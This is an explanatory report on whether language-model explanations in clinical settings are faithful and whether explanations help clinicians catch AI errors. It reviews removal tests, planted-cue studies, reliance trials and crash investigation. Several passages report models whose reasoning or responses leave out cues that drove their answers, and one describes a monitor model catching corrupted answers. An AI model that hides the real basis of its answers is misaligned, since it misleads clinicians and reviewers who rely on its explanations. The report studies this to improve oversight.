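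Patient records contain similar cues. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, point out that a wrong diagnosis copied from one progress note to the next can come to look like confirmed history. They tested GPT-5.4 and two open models on 8,627 questions, adding either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. GPT-5.4 gave the suggested wrong answer 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% after the bare assertion. An assertion attributed to an authority moved GPT-5.4's answers by 71 points, and one attributed to the patient moved them by 4.

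Reasoning models write a long trace before a shorter response, and companies withhold the full traces of the leading models, so a doctor usually sees only the response. On a subset of 1,153 questions, the traces mentioned the planted cue 81% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the type of cue, while the responses mentioned it 7% to 90% of the time. When the cue was a bare assertion, GPT-5.4's responses left it out 87% of the time, and 61% of those responses gave the planted answer. Leaving out a fabricated claim was much less worrying, since only 2% of the responses that did so gave the planted answer.

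Linzmayer and Elhadad also had another language model try to detect corrupted answers. It caught 78% of them, with 5% false alarms, when given an open model's trace and guidance on what to look for. It never caught more than 32% from responses alone. The FDA may exempt a language model if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, but a response by itself is often a poor guide to that basis.

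*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is right in a narrow sense, because the facts the explanation gives may also have influenced the answer, so it is incomplete rather than false. But a review board investigating a wrong diagnosis needs to know if an old note decided the answer, so for accountability, leaving that out can be as serious as stating something false.

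### Removing or changing a fact

A tester can check a stated reason directly by removing the fact it cites and asking the question again. Afolabi and colleagues had each model give up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and take this as a sign that the models made up their reasons afterwards. But GPT-5 originally got only 8 questions wrong and 92 right, so the first rate is based on far fewer questions, and the removals lowered its overall accuracy by two points. Models also tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, so those answers change more easily whatever the tester removes.

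Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a more careful test. A second language model lists the facts in a question and rewrites the question with one fact removed or realistically changed. The tested model then answers each version 50 times. The effect of a fact is

effect = Σ p′(y) ln[p′(y) / p(y)], summed over the possible answers y

where p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and p′(y) its probability after the edit. If there are several edits of the same fact, the effect is their average. Zero means that the edit changed nothing.

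In one example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a man or a woman was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. The formula gives gender an effect of 0.42, yet the explanations never mentioned it. Faithful explanations should often mention facts with large effects and rarely mention facts with small ones, so the researchers score faithfulness as the correlation between a fact's effect and how often the explanations mention it.

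On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, with too much uncertainty to rank them. Individual cases are more informative. One question describes a young woman with anorexia who has collapsed, and asks for the best long-term treatment. Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs (effect 0.07) and never mentioned that she was alert and oriented (effect 0.32), so a doctor checking them would have looked at the wrong fact. When the researchers removed her mental state from the question, Claude's usual answer changed from cognitive-behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care.

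The anorexia itself had an effect of only 0.04. Matton and colleagues suspect that after it was removed from the question, the model could still infer it from her refusal of meals and her belief that she was overweight. Replacing a fact avoids much of this problem, because the text then gives the model a different value. The researchers removed facts from the medical questions but didn't replace them, because it is hard to know how a small change in a clinical value should affect the answer.

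In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in questions given to 14 models. When they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic", for example, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form. After 72.9% of such edits, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. But two clinicians found that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5% of the edits they checked, so keeping it was usually reasonable. Some edits changed the patient's age or sex, which a good doctor might ignore if it made no difference to the question. A bad model can also score well on this measure. Meditron 7B had the best score, 26%, but its accuracy was 24%, about what guessing would give.

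Xu and colleagues also corrupted the reasoning and had the models continue from it, which typically left accuracy unchanged. Asking for an answer without any reasoning did not lower accuracy either. This is better evidence that the models did not need their written reasoning on these questions.

### The 23.3% result

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave 150 MedQA questions to six models, all small or since overtaken by newer ones. Each model answered and cited five clinical concepts. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. (The paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers imply 25%.) The rate was lowest for symptoms, at 19.2%, and highest for anatomical findings, at 31.8%.

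The share was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398). It was also lower when a model answered more consistently across ten runs (correlation −0.47). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts that give correct answers and then attach plausible clinical reasons. That may be true, but their experiment cannot show it, for three reasons.

One is overdetermination, where several clues are each enough for the answer, so removing one concept at a time misses them. Easy exam questions probably contain more of these overlapping clues, and models get easy questions right. Correct answers could therefore score lower even if the model used every clue.

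Unstable answers push the score the other way. If a model's most common answer to a question comes up in 73% of runs, a new run will differ from any earlier answer at least 27% of the time, even if nobody changes the question. The paper reports each model's consistency but does not subtract these chance changes. The table does so, assuming that the removal runs used the same settings as the repeated runs:

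| Model | Removals that changed the answer | Changes expected with nothing removed (at least) | Excess in percentage points (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 33% | 8% | 25 |
| MedGemma 27B | 23% | 4% | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 8% | 17 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 28% | 17% | 11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% | 4 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 28% | 27% | 1 |

About half of the changes could therefore be chance. OpenBioLLM, which tied for second place on the raw score, falls to last.

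Chance changes could also produce the gap between right and wrong answers. Suppose, in an invented example, that the cited facts have no effect on a model's answers. On 80% of the questions, the model gets 90% right and changes its answer in 5% of reruns. On the other 20%, it gets 40% right and changes its answer in half of reruns. Its correct answers would score 0.095 and its wrong ones 0.32. Part of the observed gap may still come from the facts, because each fact may have more effect when two answers are almost equally likely.

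The third problem is that some "removed" concepts were never in the question. In the paper's worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and chose low parathyroid hormone as the likely finding. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial features or the mother's substance use did not. The paper also counts "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" as causes of the answer, which brings the score to 3 out of 5, but neither term appears in the case as printed. If the software deleted nothing, the model answered the same question differently. If it deleted the words "low parathyroid hormone", it removed the answer option. The model also changed its answer on one of three paraphrases of this case.

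Bolla and colleagues also warn that different models can agree on an answer for different reasons. They found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. But a single model's concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14% between repeated runs, so the low overlap between models may reflect varied wording as much as different reasoning.

### Control runs that would settle it

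*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the general point that tests of faithfulness must allow for answers that vary between runs. For the removal test, a few additional runs would separate the possible explanations:

- Ask the unchanged question, say, 50 times and each edited question 50 times, with the same settings, and compare how often each answer appears.
- Remove facts of similar length that the model did not cite. If these change the answer as often, the citations carry no information.
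- Remove all the facts that point to the same answer together, as well as one at a time.
- Save every edited question, confirm that the deleted words were in the original, and ask a clinician whether the correct answer has changed.
- Compare right and wrong answers only among questions that the model answered equally consistently.

These runs would take little compute for a single disputed recommendation. A reviewer could then write, "The model recommended penicillin in 3 of 50 runs on the original record, and in 46 of 50 when we changed only 'penicillin allergy' to 'no known allergies'." (These numbers are invented.) Such a result would be evidence that the allergy entry affects the model's recommendation, whether or not the model's explanation mentioned it.

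The published tests also mostly use multiple-choice questions, but doctors are more likely to ask for a list of possible diagnoses. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends extending removal tests to such lists, in a separate experiment on the model. Graders who only read the output could not detect an unfaithful reason that makes medical sense.

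### Counterfactual cases and demographic labels

*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), a companion study by the same three researchers, used the same six models and apparently the same 150 questions. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a specified different answer correct. In one successful attempt, MedGemma doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct heparin dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. MedGemma succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts. The DeepSeek model succeeded in 10.0%, even though it answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly.

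Answering a question and knowing what would change the answer do seem to be different abilities. But the researchers always chose as the target the first option that differed from the model's answer, and there may be no small change that makes that option correct. The 25.3% therefore reflects both the models' failures and tasks that may have been impossible.

The researchers also added race and sex to the start of each case, in six combinations. The answer with a label differed from the answer without one in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). This is weak evidence of bias because, based on the consistency figures from Bolla and colleagues, at least 12% of answers would change even without a label. The labels also gave an age of 45 whenever the software missed the patient's real age, so one case described the patient first as a 45-year-old white man and then as a 25-year-old woman. A fairer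 test would compare versions that differ only in race, over many runs.

GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, flagged 3,128 possible stereotypes in the explanations, but no clinician checked them. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues rightly present their results as a way to select cases for review.

### Getting some use out of unfaithful reasons

An explanation can be incomplete and still help someone predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's behaviour 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurately after seeing its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Larger proprietary models were not clearly better at this than smaller ones, so there is little reason to expect explanations to become complete as models grow.

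*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a method intended to make a model's answer fit its explanation. Software deletes every fact that the explanation does not cite as a reason, then asks the model again. This improved faithfulness on two datasets, but it does not help when an explanation cites a fact that had no effect. It could also be dangerous in medicine. If the explanation omitted a penicillin allergy, the software would delete the allergy, and the model might then give a harmful answer with a faithful explanation.

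### Intervening on the reasoning and inside the model

Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested whether reasoning can carry the influence of a cue it never mentions. They took 40 traces in which the smallest model, with 14 billion parameters, had reached the planted answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the same question with the cue removed, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining bias towards the planted answer had to come from the partial reasoning.

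In the typical trace, the planted answer became at least 50% likely about a third of the way through after a fabricated claim, and nearly three quarters of the way through after a bare assertion. The later rise may partly reflect reasoning approaching its conclusion. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they had no comparison traces from questions without a cue.

Xu and colleagues could corrupt the reasoning without lowering accuracy, which seems to contradict this result. But in their test the model could probably recover the answer from the intact question, whereas here the question no longer contained the cue. Written reasoning can therefore be enough to produce an answer in one test and unnecessary in another.

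Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can go further, with a method called activation patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes the steps. Applied to the penicillin case, they would be:

1. Run the model on a record with a penicillin allergy and on the same record without it, and save the internal activity from both runs.
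2. Run the record without the allergy again, but at one chosen place in the network, substitute the activity saved from the record with the allergy.
3. Measure how much the output changes.

If the model avoids penicillin 10% of the time without the substitution and 70% with it, the effect is 60 percentage points. The activity at that place is then enough to make the model more likely to avoid penicillin in this record.

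Joshi and colleagues explain why this result is not enough to call this part of the network "the allergy mechanism". Other parts may carry the same information, so the model might still avoid penicillin if this part stopped working. Researchers can look for such backups by making the opposite substitution, putting activity from the record without the allergy into the run on the record with it. Even then, they have tested only the records they used. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that the results depend on how researchers alter the input and which output they measure.

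Similar caution applies to steering, in which researchers add a pattern to a model's internal activity to shift its output in a chosen direction. A pattern that makes the model recommend more tests gives researchers a way to control that behaviour. It does not prove that the model uses the same pattern to represent clinical caution, because the pattern may mix several concepts or work through a route the model does not normally use.

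Joshi and colleagues want researchers who make general claims about a model's internal mechanisms to state exactly what they are estimating, which interventions they used, which other explanations would fit the results equally well, and why the results should carry over to new inputs. If every patient with an allergy in the test records is also elderly, for example, a pattern that appears to track allergies may actually track age. More records of the same kind won't show which it tracks, so the researchers need records in which allergy status changes without age, or age without allergy status.

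These requirements address failures that have already occurred. Joshi and colleagues cite cases where edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and where methods for reading internal activity failed on new kinds of data. They also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence, often because of verbs such as "encodes". This finding concerns the wording of the claims, so the experiments may still be sound.

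A hospital usually cannot see the internal activity of a commercial model it uses, so it has to rely on edits to the text or on the developer's account. A developer who claims that a model has a mechanism for checking allergies should be able to show that disabling the mechanism makes the model miss allergies, including in reworded records and for drugs not in the original test.

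## Testing whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Even an explanation that passes tests like these may not help a clinician notice that the model is wrong. Only experiments that include wrong outputs can show whether it helps or, as Ghassemi and Babic expect, gives false reassurance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so the improvement it reports cannot come from participants catching the model's errors.

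### Right and wrong advice, followed and overruled

For accountability, the outcome that matters is whether clinicians follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and overruling right advice is under-reliance. In this invented example, a doctor sees 100 cases, and the system is right about 80 of them:

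| | Right advice followed | Right advice overruled | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| With explanations | 76 | 4 | 15 | 5 |

The explanations raise the number of appropriate decisions from 74 to 81, so they would look like a success in a study that reported only the average. But the doctor now follows 15 wrong answers instead of 10. If following a wrong answer does more than 2.4 times as much harm as overruling a right one, the explanations do more harm than good. They also make her less discerning. She used to follow right advice 30 percentage points more often than wrong advice (80% against 50%), and now the gap is 20 points (95% against 75%).

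A 2024 trial, described in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), had a similar result. It compared local explanations, which concern the particular image, with global ones, which concern the model in general. When the advice was right, doctors were accurate 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Local explanations would give higher average accuracy in any hospital where the advice is usually right, even though they did not help doctors catch wrong advice.

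Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice separately also prevents overclaiming. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but according to the paper, this is not evidence that participants could tell right advice from wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model made people rely more on predictions without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate. People who saw only the prediction already relied on it more when it was accurate.

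### Causability and its scale

Researchers more often ask clinicians what they think of an explanation than test whether it helps them catch errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Thirty-three explicitly measured whether the explanations were understandable, and 25 of those had positive results. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations affect clinicians' uncritical acceptance of wrong outputs. Two of the six had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results, and one found no effect.

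Causability should in principle cover more than opinions, because Holzinger and colleagues require an explanation to produce causal understanding effectively and efficiently, as well as to satisfy the expert. To measure causability, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, proposed the System Causability Scale, modelled on a usability questionnaire from 1986. The user rates ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In shortened form, they are:

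1. The data included all the relevant known causal factors, in enough detail.
2. I understood the explanations in the context of my work.
3. I could change the level of detail.
4. I needed no help to understand the explanations.
5. The explanations helped me understand causality.
6. I could use them with what I already know.
7. I found no inconsistencies between them.
8. Most people would quickly learn to understand them.
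9. I needed no further references, such as guidelines.
10. I received them in a timely and efficient way.

The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, so it runs from 0.2 to 1. For example, one doctor rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates the ten-year risk of coronary artery disease. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86.

Only statements 1 and 5 mention causes. A clinician who strongly disagreed with both and strongly agreed with the other eight would give a score of 0.84, almost the same as the Framingham tool's. Users should therefore report the ten ratings as well as the total. The usual benchmark is also doubtful. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as average, which matches the average of 68 out of 100 on the usability questionnaire. But scores on that questionnaire start at 0, while scores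 on this scale start at 0.2, so the equivalent average is about 0.74.

*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) notes that both questionnaires were meant to be quick rather than rigorously valid. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) describes an Italian version, for which researchers removed statement 8 after an expert review and reworded statements 1, 3 and 5, including both causal statements.

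A more basic objection is that people can feel they understand something they have misunderstood. The doctor who rated the Framingham tool gave it 5 out of 5 for helping to understand causality. One of the tool's inputs is treatment for high blood pressure, and in the PREDICT equations this kind of input makes a protective drug look harmful. The doctor may have known this, but would have given the same rating after misreading it.

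Studies have found gaps between what clinicians report about AI output and their measured understanding or behavior. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran and colleagues had intensive care doctors choose doses of fluid and vasopressors with no advice, with information about other doctors' choices, with an AI recommendation, or with an AI recommendation and its feature scores. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

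Researchers could better test causal understanding by asking questions that have right answers. They could ask a doctor whether the model's score would be higher or lower without the treatment entry, and then whether stopping the tablets would lower the patient's risk. A doctor who answers "lower" and then "no" understands that a change that lowers the model's score may not lower the patient's risk.

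### A deliberately biased model

The best-known experiment with wrong AI outputs is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised study of 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. One biased model overestimated the likelihood of heart failure in patients with obesity, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

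Without AI, they were accurate 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| | Output only | Output and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes zero, so they may have had no effect, and even its upper limit is less than two thirds of the loss.

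This is discouraging because the heatmaps did show signs of the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The experiment was limited, though, because clinicians had only three biased cases in which to notice a pattern and no real patient to re-examine. According to Live Science, heatmaps appeared only when the model scored a diagnosis at 50 or more out of 100, so clinicians got no explanation when a score was wrongly below 50.

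### Specialists, beginners and individuals

Explanations may help some clinicians more than others. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study in which Gaube and colleagues had 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine assess eight chest X-rays. Explanations did not significantly improve the radiologists' performance, but the other doctors benefited. All the advice they received was correct, so the benefit came from accepting good advice, and the study did not test whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice.

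Non-specialists and beginners probably need the most help with bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong and 79.7% when it was right. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. This is some of the clearest evidence of automation bias in medicine, but real products may be wrong less often, and readers may respond differently to a tool they have used for months.

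Another mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, added explanations to the suggestions. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and wrong 72% of the time when it was incorrect. They consulted the heatmaps often, frequently before looking at the suggestion. Yet Ud Din and colleagues, who report 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, say that neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced over-reliance. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a poor explanation algorithm did not cause this result.

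AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, however, reports a study of manipulated scans in which heatmaps reduced biased decisions among junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0%. About one in five manipulated cases still misled readers overall. Heatmaps may work better when the manipulation leaves visible traces on them, but that would need testing.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, looked at how individuals differ. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an added explanation that matched parts of the image to similar parts of training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation, though the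 second fall was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had used its estimates unchanged.

Advice about a number is rarely exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues compared the model with the clinician. If the model was closer to the truth than her unaided estimate, she should have moved towards it, and otherwise she should not have. By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. The measure classifies her behaviour and ignores how far she moved. For that, the researchers used the weight of advice:

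weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

The average weight given to the model's estimate was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them. A weight of 0.65 means that a clinician who first estimates 200 days, then sees the model's estimate of 220, moves 65% of the way toward it and settles on 213.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, six participants became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, one by 4.6 days. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to improve, which conflicts with Nagendran and colleagues' finding. Some of this variation may be chance, since there were only ten participants. All of them also saw the explanations last, so practice could have contributed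 to any improvement.

### Trials of written reasoning

The most encouraging recent trial tested explanations from a language model. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each of them 20 published cases. The first group worked without AI. The second got GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third got its list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth got one diagnosis with its step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got little or no explanation.

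The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when they saw the reasoning. When they saw only the diagnosis and a brief explanation, they did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct. The reasoning looks protective only when compared with the list of five diagnoses, where radiologists followed a wrong top diagnosis 63.3% or 80.0% of the time.

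GPT-4 was also right about 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it did not. That one case could account for a difference of up to five percentage points. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it had no significant effect among cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. It probably helped radiologists accept right answers, but it has not been shown to help them catch errors.

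A model's stated reasoning could help clinicians catch errors even if it isn't faithful, because a radiologist can check a statement such as "the lesion does not enhance with contrast" against the scan whether or not it influenced the model.

Reviews of the wider literature don't clearly show whether explanations help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only studies with at least 30 health professionals. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong recommendations. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), cited in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, likewise found that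 explanations based on features or rules often have no benefit over the prediction alone. Ud Din and colleagues judged the imaging studies too different to pool.

### Why clinicians miss the errors

An explanation can reveal errors only if it looks different when the model is wrong. As an invented example, suppose that a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and that the heatmap looks odd in 60% of the wrong cases and 30% of the right ones. The model would then be wrong in only 18% of the cases with odd heatmaps, and a clinician who overruled it in all of them would reject more than four right answers for each wrong one. Clinicians in *PulmoX-Net* did see artefacts highlighted on some correctly classified scans. Clinicians who ignore odd heatmaps may therefore be responding sensibly to a weak signal.

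The opposite problem is a wrong answer with a plausible heatmap. If a model mistakes heart failure for pneumonia, the heatmap may highlight the lungs just as it would for a correct diagnosis, because it shows where the model found evidence but not how the model interpreted it. If the model misses a disease, there may be no highlighted region. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly reported no cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they looked less at the cancers. To prevent this, an explanation would have to direct attention to places the model had dismissed.

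Checking also takes time, which is why the FDA does not rely on it for urgent decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, links over-reliance in some studies to time pressure and to explanations that users found highly reassuring. More detail may also make clinicians' decisions worse. In a breast cancer study of 28 clinicians, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, adding tumour locations and other information to the AI output reduced both understanding and diagnostic accuracy.

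Finally, clinicians often don't know how a model usually fails. They could easily dismiss a highlighted bone on one X-ray as a quirk, but would take it more seriously if they knew that the model tends to diagnose pneumonia in the very old. An explanation of a single output cannot reveal this tendency, because the pattern appears only across many patients.

### What has worked better

Some evidence supports showing clinicians how certain the model is. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of suspicious breast lesions, a heatmap alone did not improve radiologists' accuracy, but a heatmap with the model's level of certainty improved it by 2.8%. Jackson and colleagues describe another study in which displaying certainty improved diagnosis overall but worsened it when the system was highly certain. The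 certainty figure has to be calibrated, so that about 90% of outputs marked 90% certain are right. Calibration may hold on average but fail for one group, so a biased model can be most certain about the patients it gets wrong.

*Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* recommends displaying calibrated confidence and an alert when a case is unlike the training data. It also recommends logging each time a clinician overrules the system and what happened to the patient. A hospital that kept this log and also recorded the advice clinicians followed could fill in the four columns of the table at the start of this section for its own staff.

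Showing clinicians contrary evidence is the other promising idea. Both positive safety results in the review by Ud Din and colleagues come from designs that made clinicians compare alternatives. A "judicial" design showed ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. A "frictional" design showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a highlighted region, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

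The evidence is too weak to support Ud Din and colleagues' conclusion that example-based explanations help clinicians without making them complacent. The two studies were small, and the strongest trial of examples, with 118 participants, did not involve experts and mainly measured satisfaction, trust and understanding. The review also mentions a study in which comparisons with typical training cases raised clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. That study is evidence against examples, but the review discusses it among the failures of heatmaps and feature scores. The benefit may come from having to consider why the system could be wrong. If so, similar cases that all support the output would not help.

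The evidence for training is weaker. In an RSNA press release, Dratsch suggested teaching users how a system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. But in the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, knowing more about AI in general either had no effect on clinicians' performance or worsened it. Showing clinicians which kinds of patient a particular model gets wrong seems more promising, because it helps them recognize when to doubt the model, but this needs its own trial.

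### What a good trial would look like

The trial should use the clinicians, the version of the model and the display that the hospital intends to use. Chance should assign the clinicians to one of four groups:

- no AI
- the output alone
- the output with its explanation
- the output with a false explanation

The last group shows whether the content of the explanation matters. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers made false explanations by shuffling the contributions among the features, then showed them to clinicians without telling them the explanations were false. If clinicians do equally well with false explanations, the content of the true ones isn't helping them. Such tests should use past cases, never patients awaiting treatment, and the researchers should tell the clinicians afterwards.

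A trial should include enough of the model's own mistakes, including missed disease. It needs about 385 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40%. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases and each clinician reads 50, that takes about 77 clinicians per group, and somewhat more because decisions by the same clinician are correlated. The median study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues had ten clinicians in total. Researchers can include extra errors to save time, but clinicians who see an error in every third case may become more watchful than they would be at work.

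As their main outcomes, researchers should measure the share of correct advice that clinicians follow and the share of wrong advice that they overrule. They should also record the final diagnosis, since a clinician can replace one wrong answer with another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends judging support by objective performance and recovery from errors, not only by confidence and trust. Researchers should fix these measures in advance and report how much individual clinicians differ, because some may do worse even when the average improves.

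A trial on past cases still can't show what happens on a ward. In the only real-time deployment that Ud Din and colleagues found, 45 emergency doctors did not change their diagnoses after seeing accurate AI predictions with heatmaps. None of the 51 studies measured patient outcomes, and none followed clinicians long enough to see whether they stopped reading the explanations. A hospital could learn both by randomly assigning wards to use the tool with or without explanations for a year, then comparing missed diagnoses, treatments and deaths.

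## Finding out what caused an accident

A trial can show that wards using a tool miss more diagnoses on average, but it cannot show whether the tool caused a particular patient's death. Crash investigators have long experience of establishing what caused a specific harm.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to prevent future ones. It does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. Its investigators gather records from several sources, build a timeline, compare it with how the system was supposed to work, and ask which changes would have prevented the accident. They also look for underlying causes of the immediate failure, such as poor supervision.

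When an AI system was involved, they can do this only if someone kept enough data to repeat the case. The table compares what investigators had after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, with what they would need if software missed a bleed on a head scan.

| Record | Tempe crash | Missed bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Laser, radar and camera data | The scan exactly as the model received it |
| Version | Software release 2018.071.3pl | Model version and alert threshold |
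| Outputs | Each classification and predicted path, with times | The score, any alert, and their times |
| What the user saw and did | Video of the operator; everything her tablet displayed and every tap | What the screen showed, when the radiologist opened the scan, what she did next |
| Other equipment | The car's own data modules | Whether the paging system delivered the alert |
| Means of replay | Playback of the sensor data; simulations | A stored copy of the model that can process the scan again |

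Investigators should first rerun the system with nothing changed. If the output differs from the original, the record is missing something that affected it, and a rerun with one thing changed would prove little.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's logs:

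| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
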